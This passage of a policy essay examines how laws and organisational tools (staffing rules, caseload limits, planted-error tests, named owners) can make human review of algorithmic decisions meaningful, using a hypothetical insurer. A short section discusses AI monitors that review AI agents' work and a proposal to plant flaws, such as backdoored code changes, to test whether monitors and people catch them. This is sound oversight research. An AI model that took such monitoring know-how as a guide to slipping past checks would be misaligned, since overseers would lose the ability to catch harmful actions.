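The amendment weakened Article 4, on "AI literacy", which covers all AI systems and has applied since February 2025. Developers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that deployers of high-risk systems still face the more specific training duty in Article 26.

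Even the weaker duty may matter after an accident. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm, and advises organisations to record their training. But an insurer could train its nurse well on automation bias, record the training, and still assign fifteen cases an hour, which may leave the nurse too little time to apply the training.

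### Enough people, with power and protection

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, comes closer to regulating the number of reviewers. It covers companies, such as food-delivery and ride-hailing firms, that use automated systems to organise paid work through an app or website. About 43 million people in the EU work this way. Here the affected person is usually a courier or driver, and the reviewer is a platform employee who examines its software's decisions or recommendations about them.

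Article 10(2) requires platforms to "ensure sufficient human resources for the effective oversight and evaluation" of how individual decisions affect these workers. These staff must have the "authority necessary to exercise that function, including for overriding automated decisions". They must also have "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for doing their job, a protection with no equivalent in the AI Act. A platform that cut a reviewer's bonus because she overrode its software would risk breaching Article 10(2).

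The Directive does not define "sufficient", but the formula for review capacity can help test whether staffing is sufficient. Suppose a delivery platform's software recommends suspending 3,000 couriers' accounts a month, and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to examine each case. The platform would need 1,000 hours of review a month, or about seven reviewers with 150 hours each. Two reviewers would have six minutes per case.

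The platform might reply that Article 10(2) concerns staff who monitor the system's effects, and that they would only need to check a sample. A different paragraph requires a human to make every decision to suspend or close an account, and it has no staffing rule. A regulator could answer that a platform can hardly oversee such decisions effectively if the people making them have no time to think.

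Other provisions let couriers challenge the software themselves. These rules apply whether the software makes a decision or only supports one, so a platform cannot avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer, as it might under Article 22 of the GDPR. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect. Couriers, except some business users, can ask for a review and must receive a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated their rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation, and take steps to prevent similar decisions.

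Platforms must also evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. Most of these protections extend to self-employed couriers, but a ban on using automated systems to put "undue pressure" on workers protects only those with an employment relationship.

Data protection authorities will enforce the rules on algorithms as far as they concern personal data, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Member states must set penalties for other breaches and give workers a way to claim compensation.

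### Four countries met the deadline

A directive obliges member states to change their own laws, and workers cannot normally rely on it directly against a private company. The deadline for this directive was 2 December 2026. All but four states missed it, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed only three, without Lithuania.

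Haász reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met some of the Directive's requirements, and that Malta and Cyprus had rules giving platform workers employment status. Germany was further behind. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026), published in November, reports that the upper house of parliament was still calling on the government to present a draft bill.

On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported. The Commission can sue late states, but that may take years. Until Germany passes a law, a reviewer at a Berlin delivery company who is fired for overriding its software must rely on ordinary German employment law.

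### Workloads in New South Wales

New South Wales addressed the problem through workplace safety law. The NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which includes very simple software. Section 21A requires a business to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that workers' health and safety is not at risk when such a system allocates their work.

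The business must also consider whether the allocation leads to any of these risks:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

The first two describe the hypothetical nurse's hourly target and appraisal formula more directly than anything in the AI Act. The section turns part of the common-law duty to provide a safe system of work into an explicit rule about software.

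The bill also lets a union official who holds a safety entry permit and suspects a breach require the business to give "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect the relevant system. The safety regulator, SafeWork NSW, must publish guidelines on this power, and the state's Industrial Relations Commission can settle disputes about entry. SafeWork NSW can order improvements, and a business that breaches its safety duties commits an offence.

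Parliament passed the Act but left the government to set its start date by proclamation. In the first half of 2026, LSJ, the journal of the state's Law Society, reported that section 21A still had no start date.

### Safe for the nurse, unsafe for the patient

Section 21A protects workers, but a pace of work that doesn't harm a nurse can still endanger her patients. The hypothetical nurse may not be tired after her shift, because her hourly target leaves no time for most of the reading that would have tired her. An inspector who asked only about her health might find nothing wrong.

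An employer can also comply in ways that make decisions worse. Suppose the nurse is exhausted and her union complains. The insurer could hire a second nurse, which would also help patients, or it could let the software refuse the simplest-looking cases without her, where the law allows. Either step would halve her workload, but the second would remove what little review the patients in those cases had.

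The state's older safety legislation requires businesses to avoid endangering other people through their work, which might cover a patient who falls at home. It would not help someone who lost only money because a hurried official wrongly refused their benefit claim. The new section's reference to discrimination is not expressly limited to workers, but it only adds to what a business must consider when protecting workers.

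Worker protection can still help outsiders indirectly. A union official with access to the system could find out in an afternoon that a nurse has four minutes per case, which a patient has no way of knowing. Tired reviewers probably make more mistakes, so limiting their workload should prevent some errors. But a law meant to protect patients would have to require someone to measure how many wrong refusals get through at a given pace, and section 21A does not.

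### Cost, vagueness and trade secrets

EU legislators partly accepted employers' complaints about cost. The European Union's amendment changed Article 4 on the grounds that a strict literacy duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, written for the employers' law firm Littler, call the Directive's duties to consult workers' representatives "onerous" and point out that many Irish companies have no such representatives. In Germany, the Federal Labour Court ruled in January 2026 that a delivery area run purely through an app cannot have its own works council.

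The Directive answers part of this objection. A platform whose workers have no representatives may inform the workers directly. Where there are representatives, a platform has to pay for an expert to advise them only if it has more than 250 workers in the country and the expense is proportionate. Staffing is a bigger cost, but if the invented insurer hires too few nurses to read every record, wrong refusals harm patients. That does not justify unlimited spending, and words such as "sufficient" and "reasonably practicable" leave room to ask whether more review would prevent enough harm to be worth the money.

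The same wording is open to the complaint that nobody knows what the laws require. Ogletree Deakins, another employers' law firm, describes the Directive's safety duties, including the duty to assess psychosocial risks, as "ambiguous". The complaint is fair, because an honest company may not know whether twelve cases an hour is acceptable. A fixed legal limit would be worse, because twelve an hour may be slow for matching billing codes and reckless for reading stroke patients' records. Regulators could help both employers and reviewers by publishing worked examples for particular tasks, since vague duties also leave reviewers unsure when they have grounds to complain.

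When outsiders can inspect a company's software, the company may fear that its trade secrets will reach a competitor, for example through a union official who learns how the system sets prices or ranks workers. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the AI Act expressly preserves trade secrets when one developer must pass technical information to another that takes over its system. The Directive lets courts order platforms to disclose confidential evidence if the courts have effective means of protecting it. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

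Inspectors can often avoid the conflict by asking for less information. To judge whether a workload is excessive, they need the number of cases, the time spent on each and the rules for appraising staff, but seldom the source code. The judge in the *Lokken* case made a similar distinction between staff records and source code.

### When the developer's default sets the pace

Suppose the nurse's software gives each reviewer a new case every four minutes and closes the previous one with the model's recommendation. The developer set this interval, and the insurer cannot change it. Hiring a second nurse would shorten the queue but would not give either nurse more time per patient.

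If the AI Act's high-risk duties applied, Article 14 would be the best remedy, because people cannot effectively oversee a system that closes a case before they can read it. But the article sets no minimum time for review, and the developer could argue that four minutes is enough to read the software's summary. The insurer could say that Article 26 requires it to follow the developer's instructions. Each could argue that the other was at fault. If the software was on the market before December 2027 and its design did not change, a private insurer's nurse might have no protection under either article.

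The other two laws put the duty on the organisation that uses the software. Under the Directive, a delivery platform that rented such a system would have to provide effective oversight, but the company that built the system would have no duties unless it was also a platform. Section 21A likewise applies to the business that allocates work. The older New South Wales legislation also puts duties on those who design or supply workplace equipment, but it was written with machinery in mind, and it is unclear whether software alone would count.

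A business in New South Wales might argue that it was not "reasonably practicable" to change a setting it did not control. That defence would be weak if the business could have bought a different product or refused to sign the contract. It would be stronger for a small clinic with only one available supplier. The developer has the most control over the pace in that clinic, even though it has the fewest explicit duties about pace outside the AI Act.

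The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Platform Work Directive | New South Wales Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Digital labour platforms | Businesses that use digital work systems |
| Conditions covered | Ability to understand and override the system; training, authority and support | Staffing, authority to override, retaliation, undue pressure | Workloads, performance metrics, monitoring |
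| Whom it protects | People affected by the system | Platform workers, and staff who oversee decisions about them | Workers |
| Enforcement | Market surveillance authorities, fines | Data protection authorities, courts, national penalties | SafeWork NSW, prosecution, union inspection |
| Does it apply yet? | No; from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products | Four states met the deadline | Passed; start date still awaited in the first half of 2026 |

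## Tools for assigning and checking responsibility

Legal terms such as "sufficient" staff and "necessary support" leave each organisation to decide how many cases a reviewer may take and what happens when she falls behind. It can set and test those numbers and name someone responsible for them. Airports have planted errors in their screeners' work for decades, and researchers have compared the results with real performance. There is much less evidence for most of the other tools.

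### Before anyone uses the system

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, so the policies create false security and let agencies and vendors escape blame. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision and show by experiment that its planned form of human oversight works. The public then reviews the agency's case, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This makes the agency's leaders answerable, because they vouched for the algorithm and its oversight before any caseworker used it.

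Such an experiment can be large. Suppose a benefits agency believes that its reviewers cut the share of wrong decisions from 5 per cent to 4. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 6,700 reviewed cases and as many unreviewed ones. It could use fewer cases by adding extra wrong outputs, but people find errors more easily when errors are common, so the result would overstate how well the reviewers catch errors in normal work. An agency could also rig the result by testing its best staff in a quiet week. The result means little unless the reviewers work at the same pace and under the same appraisal rules as they will afterwards.

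Private companies have no obvious equivalent of Green's public approval, but a regulator or a board could still demand the experiment.

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who oversees what. Users describe the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. They then describe oversight at three layers. At the real-time layer, a radiologist might correct the software's report on one patient. At the systemic layer, a clinical safety officer might notice false alarms rising over several weeks and ask the developer to retrain the model. At the compliance layer, an officer enforces laws and contracts. For each layer, users record who checks, how often, with what authority, and what they can do about a problem.

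The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people shared the formal role of overseer, so each might leave a problem to the other. The trials tested whether the template was practical, not whether it reduced errors. An organisation could fill it in honestly and change nothing. For example, if the invented insurer entered "three minutes" as the time available for review, the template would not flag this as too short.

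Organisations use impact assessments to judge how much harm a system could do. Canadian federal departments must complete and publish a questionnaire before they automate a decision, and their answers place the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The department is accountable for its answers, but because it assesses its own system, it has a reason to describe the harm as mild or reversible.

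A deployer can also use the purchase contract to require the developer to disclose error rates for each type of case, hand over the logs, and let the deployer slow the flow of cases or hide the output until the reviewer has decided. This makes the developer answerable to the deployer for settings the deployer cannot change. A developer could meet the disclosure requirement with a single favourable average, so the contract should name the groups that matter, such as stroke patients who live alone. A small clinic may have too little bargaining power to get any of these terms unless it buys jointly with others.

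Safe settings also achieve little if the buyer can switch them off. Axon, an American police supplier, sells Draft One, which drafts police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that Draft One's default settings exclude incidents involving felonies or arrests. But Axon's executives have said that police agencies and prosecutors were rapidly turning off these restrictions, and that most agencies then using Draft One used it for all incidents.

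### Limits on caseload

American laboratories have worked under a legal caseload limit for decades. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that some laboratories paid technicians by the slide to examine cervical smears, and that hurried technicians were missing cancers. Congress tightened the law the next year. Under the resulting rules, a technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. The laboratory must set a limit for each technician based on performance, and must re-examine at least a tenth of the negative results.

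When software began to pick out the parts of a slide worth looking at, regulators let laboratories count a slide as half a slide if the technician examined only those parts. A technician could then examine up to 200 slides a day. The American Society of Cytopathology later recommended an average of no more than 70 a day with such software. The risk in setting any limit for AI-assisted work is that an employer may treat the legal maximum as the normal day's quota.

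A caseload limit makes the manager who assigns the work answerable. Its separate effect on missed cancers is hard to establish because the rules introduced other checks too. In the nearest large study, of hospitals in Pennsylvania, Linda Aiken and colleagues found in 2002 that each additional surgical patient per nurse was associated with 7 per cent higher odds of a patient dying within 30 days. Better-staffed hospitals may differ in other ways, so the study supports a limit but does not prove what one would achieve. Managers can evade a limit by leaving "case" undefined or by letting staff finish the day's files at home. An insurer would do better to limit the hours of review it assigns and set a minimum time for each type of case.

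### Planted errors

At many airports, software projects the image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system shows her at once whether the threat was fictional. It records every hit and miss. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a fictional threat to 2.9 per cent of bags.

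About 100 tests per screener distinguished good screeners from poor ones with a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners on average caught less than 90 per cent of the threats. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of the differences in scores come from real differences between people and the rest from luck. That is enough for comparing groups, but for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, specialists recommend at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9.

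The required number follows from the Spearman–Brown formula, which matched the airport's data well. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If 100 tests give a reliability of 0.7, an employer needs about 171 tests to reach 0.8 and 386 to reach 0.9. At this airport, the number of tests needed rose over time. As screeners came to catch nearly every planted threat, their scores became more similar and distinguished less between them. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images.

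The researchers then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79 per cent of the real items, fewer than expected from their planted-image scores. In an earlier study, screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic.

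Planted errors can make both the reviewer and her employer answerable, because they show whether one airport screener misses far more than her colleagues or all of them miss the same kind of threat. But screeners can score well by pressing the alarm for every doubtful bag, and the airport's system could not measure false alarms. An organisation that plants wrong outputs should therefore also plant correct ones, and count how many of these its reviewers overturn.

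Axon offers a weaker version for police reports. In *Reporting Live*, a trade-press interview, the company describes an option to insert obvious errors that the officer must remove before submitting. Stanley gives the example of a flying squirrel entering the scene. Deleting the squirrel shows that the officer read that sentence, but not that he would notice if the software had attributed a threat to the wrong person. Axon's chief executive said that most agencies were declining to use the option.

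### Records and equal paperwork

An employer that wants to check its reviewers' work needs to store the algorithm's output as they saw it, the documents they opened and when, their decision, and any error found later. The employer can use override rates and review times together with these errors to see where review fails, but the rates and times alone cannot show whether review works.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes such records for companies that use AI to do AI research. For a random sample of AI outputs, the company would log whether a person reviewed each one, how much other AI systems helped with the review, which defects were found, how serious they were and how long they took to find. If serious defects were as common in reviewed outputs as in unreviewed ones, managers would have to explain what the review was for. Managers could improve the figures by grading serious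 defects as minor, so someone outside the team should grade severity. Work that people and AI wrote together is also hard to classify.

Companies sometimes avoid keeping such records. An Axon executive told prosecutors that the company did not store Draft One's original drafts "by design", because it did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. EFF, an American digital-rights group, points out that without a record of which words came from the software, nobody can tell whether officers edit the drafts or rubber-stamp them. The missing draft harms defendants and could leave a careful officer unable to prove that he corrected a mistake.

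Equal paperwork means asking for the same explanation whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the system. In the model of a reviewer's choice, this removes the extra effort of overriding. Suppose an override form takes five minutes and agreeing takes one click. A nurse who overturned six refusals a day would spend half an hour on forms that a colleague who overturned none would avoid. If both had to write one sentence and cite a page of the record for every decision, which takes perhaps 30 seconds, neither would save time by agreeing.

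Green lists written justifications and supervisors' approval for overrides among the methods that still need evaluation. The earlier experiment in which people corrected fewer labels when corrections took extra work indirectly supports requiring the same paperwork for agreeing with the software as for overriding it. Staff can get around this requirement with stock phrases, especially if the software writes the reason for agreeing but the nurse must write her own reason for disagreeing. The page reference helps, because an auditor can check whether the page supports the decision. Supervisors should likewise sign off on a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the software, or on none.

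### Pay, protection and a rule for stopping

Whoever designs the appraisal scheme should be responsible for what it rewards. They can drop agreement with the system as a criterion at no cost, and paying reviewers for accuracy on planted cases gives them a reason to look for errors. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores on planted threats, though these scores partly reflect luck when there are too few tests.

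Managers can remove the formal penalty for overriding an algorithm but still punish reviewers informally, such as by giving them worse shifts or not renewing their contracts. A written ban on retaliation, like the one in the Platform Work Directive, gives a reviewer something to cite, but she may struggle to prove why she lost her shifts. Her employer can look for a pattern of retaliation by comparing what happens over a year to the staff who override most and least, after allowing for the accuracy of their decisions.

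With a stopping rule, an organisation decides in advance what to do when reviewers fall behind, so that managers do not respond by cutting the time spent on each case. Google's engineers use a similar rule for reliability. In their published example, if a service fails more often over four weeks than its target allows, the team must halt new releases, apart from urgent fixes, until the service recovers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests a measure that could trigger such a rule for AI agents. It divides the delay before someone deals with a harmful action into the time until an AI monitor flags it, the time until a person reviews the flag, and the time until someone fixes the problem. If flags wait longer and longer for review, the company has too few reviewers for the agents it is running.

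The person who can stop the system is answerable for not stopping it. Managers can get round the rule by closing cases unread to shorten the queue, or by raising the queue limit once they reach it. The organisation should therefore record every change to the limit. Planting errors in cases would show whether staff were closing them unread.

### What people do when they supervise AI

Research on how people oversee AI at work is still sparse. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most of the literature is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

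Software firms already rely heavily on machines to check machines, as in the Bun rewrite. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, AI monitors do most of the reviewing of AI companies' research processes and pass possible problems to people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, reports that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

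These users seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention. The figures do not show how many harmful actions they missed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents as they work. To test how well a company's monitors and people work together, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, across all the company's agent activity and reporting the share that neither caught. This would make the company answerable for the whole arrangement, including problems its monitors never pass to anyone.

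In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answer they had learned the AI graded too generously. They also wanted a clear explanation of their own role.

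The longest of these studies, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026), followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive, and one called it time-consuming "for the wrong reasons". The tutors rarely saw their comments change anything, because the lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality first and used them to alter the assistant only once.

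In the last weeks, the researchers gave the tutors a new interface. Tutors liked choosing which conversations to review and sharing interesting ones with colleagues, but they still doubted that their work made a difference. Eight tutors on one course cannot represent reviewers in general, but an employer could easily repeat the mistake of collecting corrections without telling reviewers what happened to them.

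The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed that he had criticised a behaviour in one conversation and its opposite in another. The researchers concluded that no interface could fix this, because someone had to decide how the assistant should behave and take responsibility for that decision, and nobody had that job. Testing reviewers with planted errors depends on the same decision, because a reviewer can fail a test only if someone has settled the right answer.

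### A named owner

One senior person should be responsible for both the standard and the conditions of review. That person needs a budget for reviewers and the power to stop the system, or they too may take the blame for things they cannot control.

Since 2016, regulators have required British banks to name the senior manager responsible for each important area. When the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank managed its main technology supplier properly. Regulators can therefore hold a named manager to account for a bought-in system without showing that the manager operated it, although having a named manager did not prevent the failure at TSB.

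A company can defeat the purpose of naming a responsible person by choosing someone junior, or by giving the staffing budget to a different executive. It can also replace that person before the consequences appear, so the record should show who held the post when the company set each target.

### Figures, inquiries and inspectors

Published figures let outsiders compare an organisation's staffing with its workload. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report how many people moderate content in each EU language and the possible error rate of their automated tools. In their first reports, in 2023, X listed 2,294 moderators for the EU and TikTok 6,125. Such figures can quickly reveal a staff shortage, but a headcount gives little indication of how long each moderator has for a post. An insurer should publish refusals per reviewer-hour, overrides, the share of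 planted errors caught and the share of appeals that succeed together, because any one of these alone would be easy to improve without improving decisions.

After a serious mistake, investigators should examine the conditions people worked under before they examine what any individual did. EDPS gives the example of a controller who misses a critical alert. Investigators should first ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage and why the procedures did not help, and then ask why the controller failed to act. Many software firms hold "blameless" reviews for a similar reason, since engineers who fear punishment hide what they did. An organisation can abuse this approach by blaming "the system" and changing nothing, so it should assign each finding to a person and set a date for fixing it.

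External auditors can find problems that people inside an organisation have stopped noticing. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers kept the system's rating in 95 per cent of cases, according to EDPS. This does not prove that officers were careless, but it gave the police a place to start looking. In 2016 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that individual airports had not sent complete results of their planted-threat tests to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. The test was good, but the agency in charge of screening did not have all the results.

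EDPS describes a proposal to rotate auditors or limit their terms, because inspectors can become too close to the organisation they inspect. Managers can also prepare for an announced visit, but preparing is much harder when an inspector arrives unannounced with her own planted cases.

### The insurer with new rules

The invented insurer's model recommends 15 refusals an hour, or 120 in an eight-hour day. The insurer's chief medical officer becomes the named owner and takes over the budget for nurses. She decides that a nurse must read the full record, which takes 15 minutes, before any refusal, and sets these rules.

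| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Caseload | At most 24 real cases per nurse a day, so five nurses |
| Planted cases | One wrong and one sound refusal per nurse a day |
| Paperwork | One sentence and a page reference for every decision |
| Appraisal | No credit for speed or for agreeing with the model |
| Stop for backlog | More than 40 refusals waiting |
| Stop for quality | Fewer than 60 of 100 planted errors caught in a month |

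Each nurse spends six and a half hours a day on 26 cases, leaving an hour and a half for breaks, phone calls and writing reasons. The planted cases are old requests with known answers.

Five nurses see about 100 planted errors in a month of 20 working days. If they catch 70, the team's true detection rate is probably between 61 and 79 per cent, which is precise enough to judge their working conditions. Each nurse has seen only about 20 errors, far too few to judge them individually. Nobody has shown that the airport's figures apply to medical records, but if they did, the insurer would need more than eight months of tests before it could fairly act on one nurse's score.

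The quality limit of 60 allows for chance variation. A team that catches 75 per cent of errors on average would fall below it less than once in 1,000 months. If the team's rate dropped to 50 per cent, it would fall below the limit about 97 per cent of the time. Whenever a team fell below the limit, the insurer would stop issuing refusals based on the model until it found the cause.

The backlog limit works faster. If one of the five nurses falls ill, the other four can take 96 of the day's 120 cases, leaving 24. The queue passes the limit of 40 on the second afternoon. Leaving patients waiting during a stop would in effect refuse them care, so the insurer approves the first week of any urgent care and has staff handle the other requests without the model. If a week of rehabilitation costs $10,000 and a temporary nurse costs $480 a day, the medical officer has a strong reason to find a temporary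 nurse on the first morning. Hospitals might try to exploit the rule by sending many requests at once, so the insurer should check unusual surges afterwards.

Under these rules, a nurse would have had time to find the physiotherapist's note about the stroke patient, and no reason to ignore it. She might still have missed it or misjudged it. If his family then asked who was responsible, the insurer could show them what she saw, how much time she had, and who decided that this was enough.

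### Do the controls cancel the savings?

The insurer's finance director could object that the company bought the model to save on nurses and now needs five where it had one. At $60 an hour, the cost of reviewing a refusal rises from $4 to $20. The director might add that if every safeguard adds staff, the insurer would do better to drop the model.

Whether that is right depends on how much the refused treatments cost. Suppose a tenth of the recommended refusals are wrong. Refusing 100 treatments worth $1,000 each appears to save $100,000, but the insurer owed its patients $10,000 of that, so the legitimate savings are $90,000. Review costs $2,000, which leaves the insurer about $88,000 if the nurses catch every error and overturn nothing else. If the treatments cost less than about $22 each, review would cost more than the legitimate savings, and the insurer should pay for the treatments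 without review.

The model also saves nurses work by approving some requests immediately, and the controls do not affect this saving. If it approves 85 of every 100 requests this way, nurses read only the other 15. Without the model, the insurer would need about 33 nurses working at the same pace to read every request.

More checking also brings diminishing returns, so the insurer need not maximise it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial summaries with one planted wrong figure. With one look at the companies' accounts, the reviewer caught a third of the errors, about twice as many as a random check would have. With nine looks it caught them all, but each additional look added less than the one before. The experiment did not involve people, whose attention also flags. The insurer could run its own version by giving nurses 10, 15 or 20 minutes for planted cases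 and seeing when extra time stops improving their results.

AI tools sometimes save no time. Stanley cites a randomised trial in one police department in which officers who used AI to draft their reports finished no faster than those who wrote them in the usual way. An organisation may not notice this if it measures the time its software saves but not the time its staff spend checking.

The objection is correct for cases like the nerve test that Cigna considered adding to its list, where a proper review would have cost more than the refusal saved. No choice of caseload or stopping rule would make such refusals both careful and profitable. The insurer would have to pay those claims, or find a cheaper way of checking them and show that it works.
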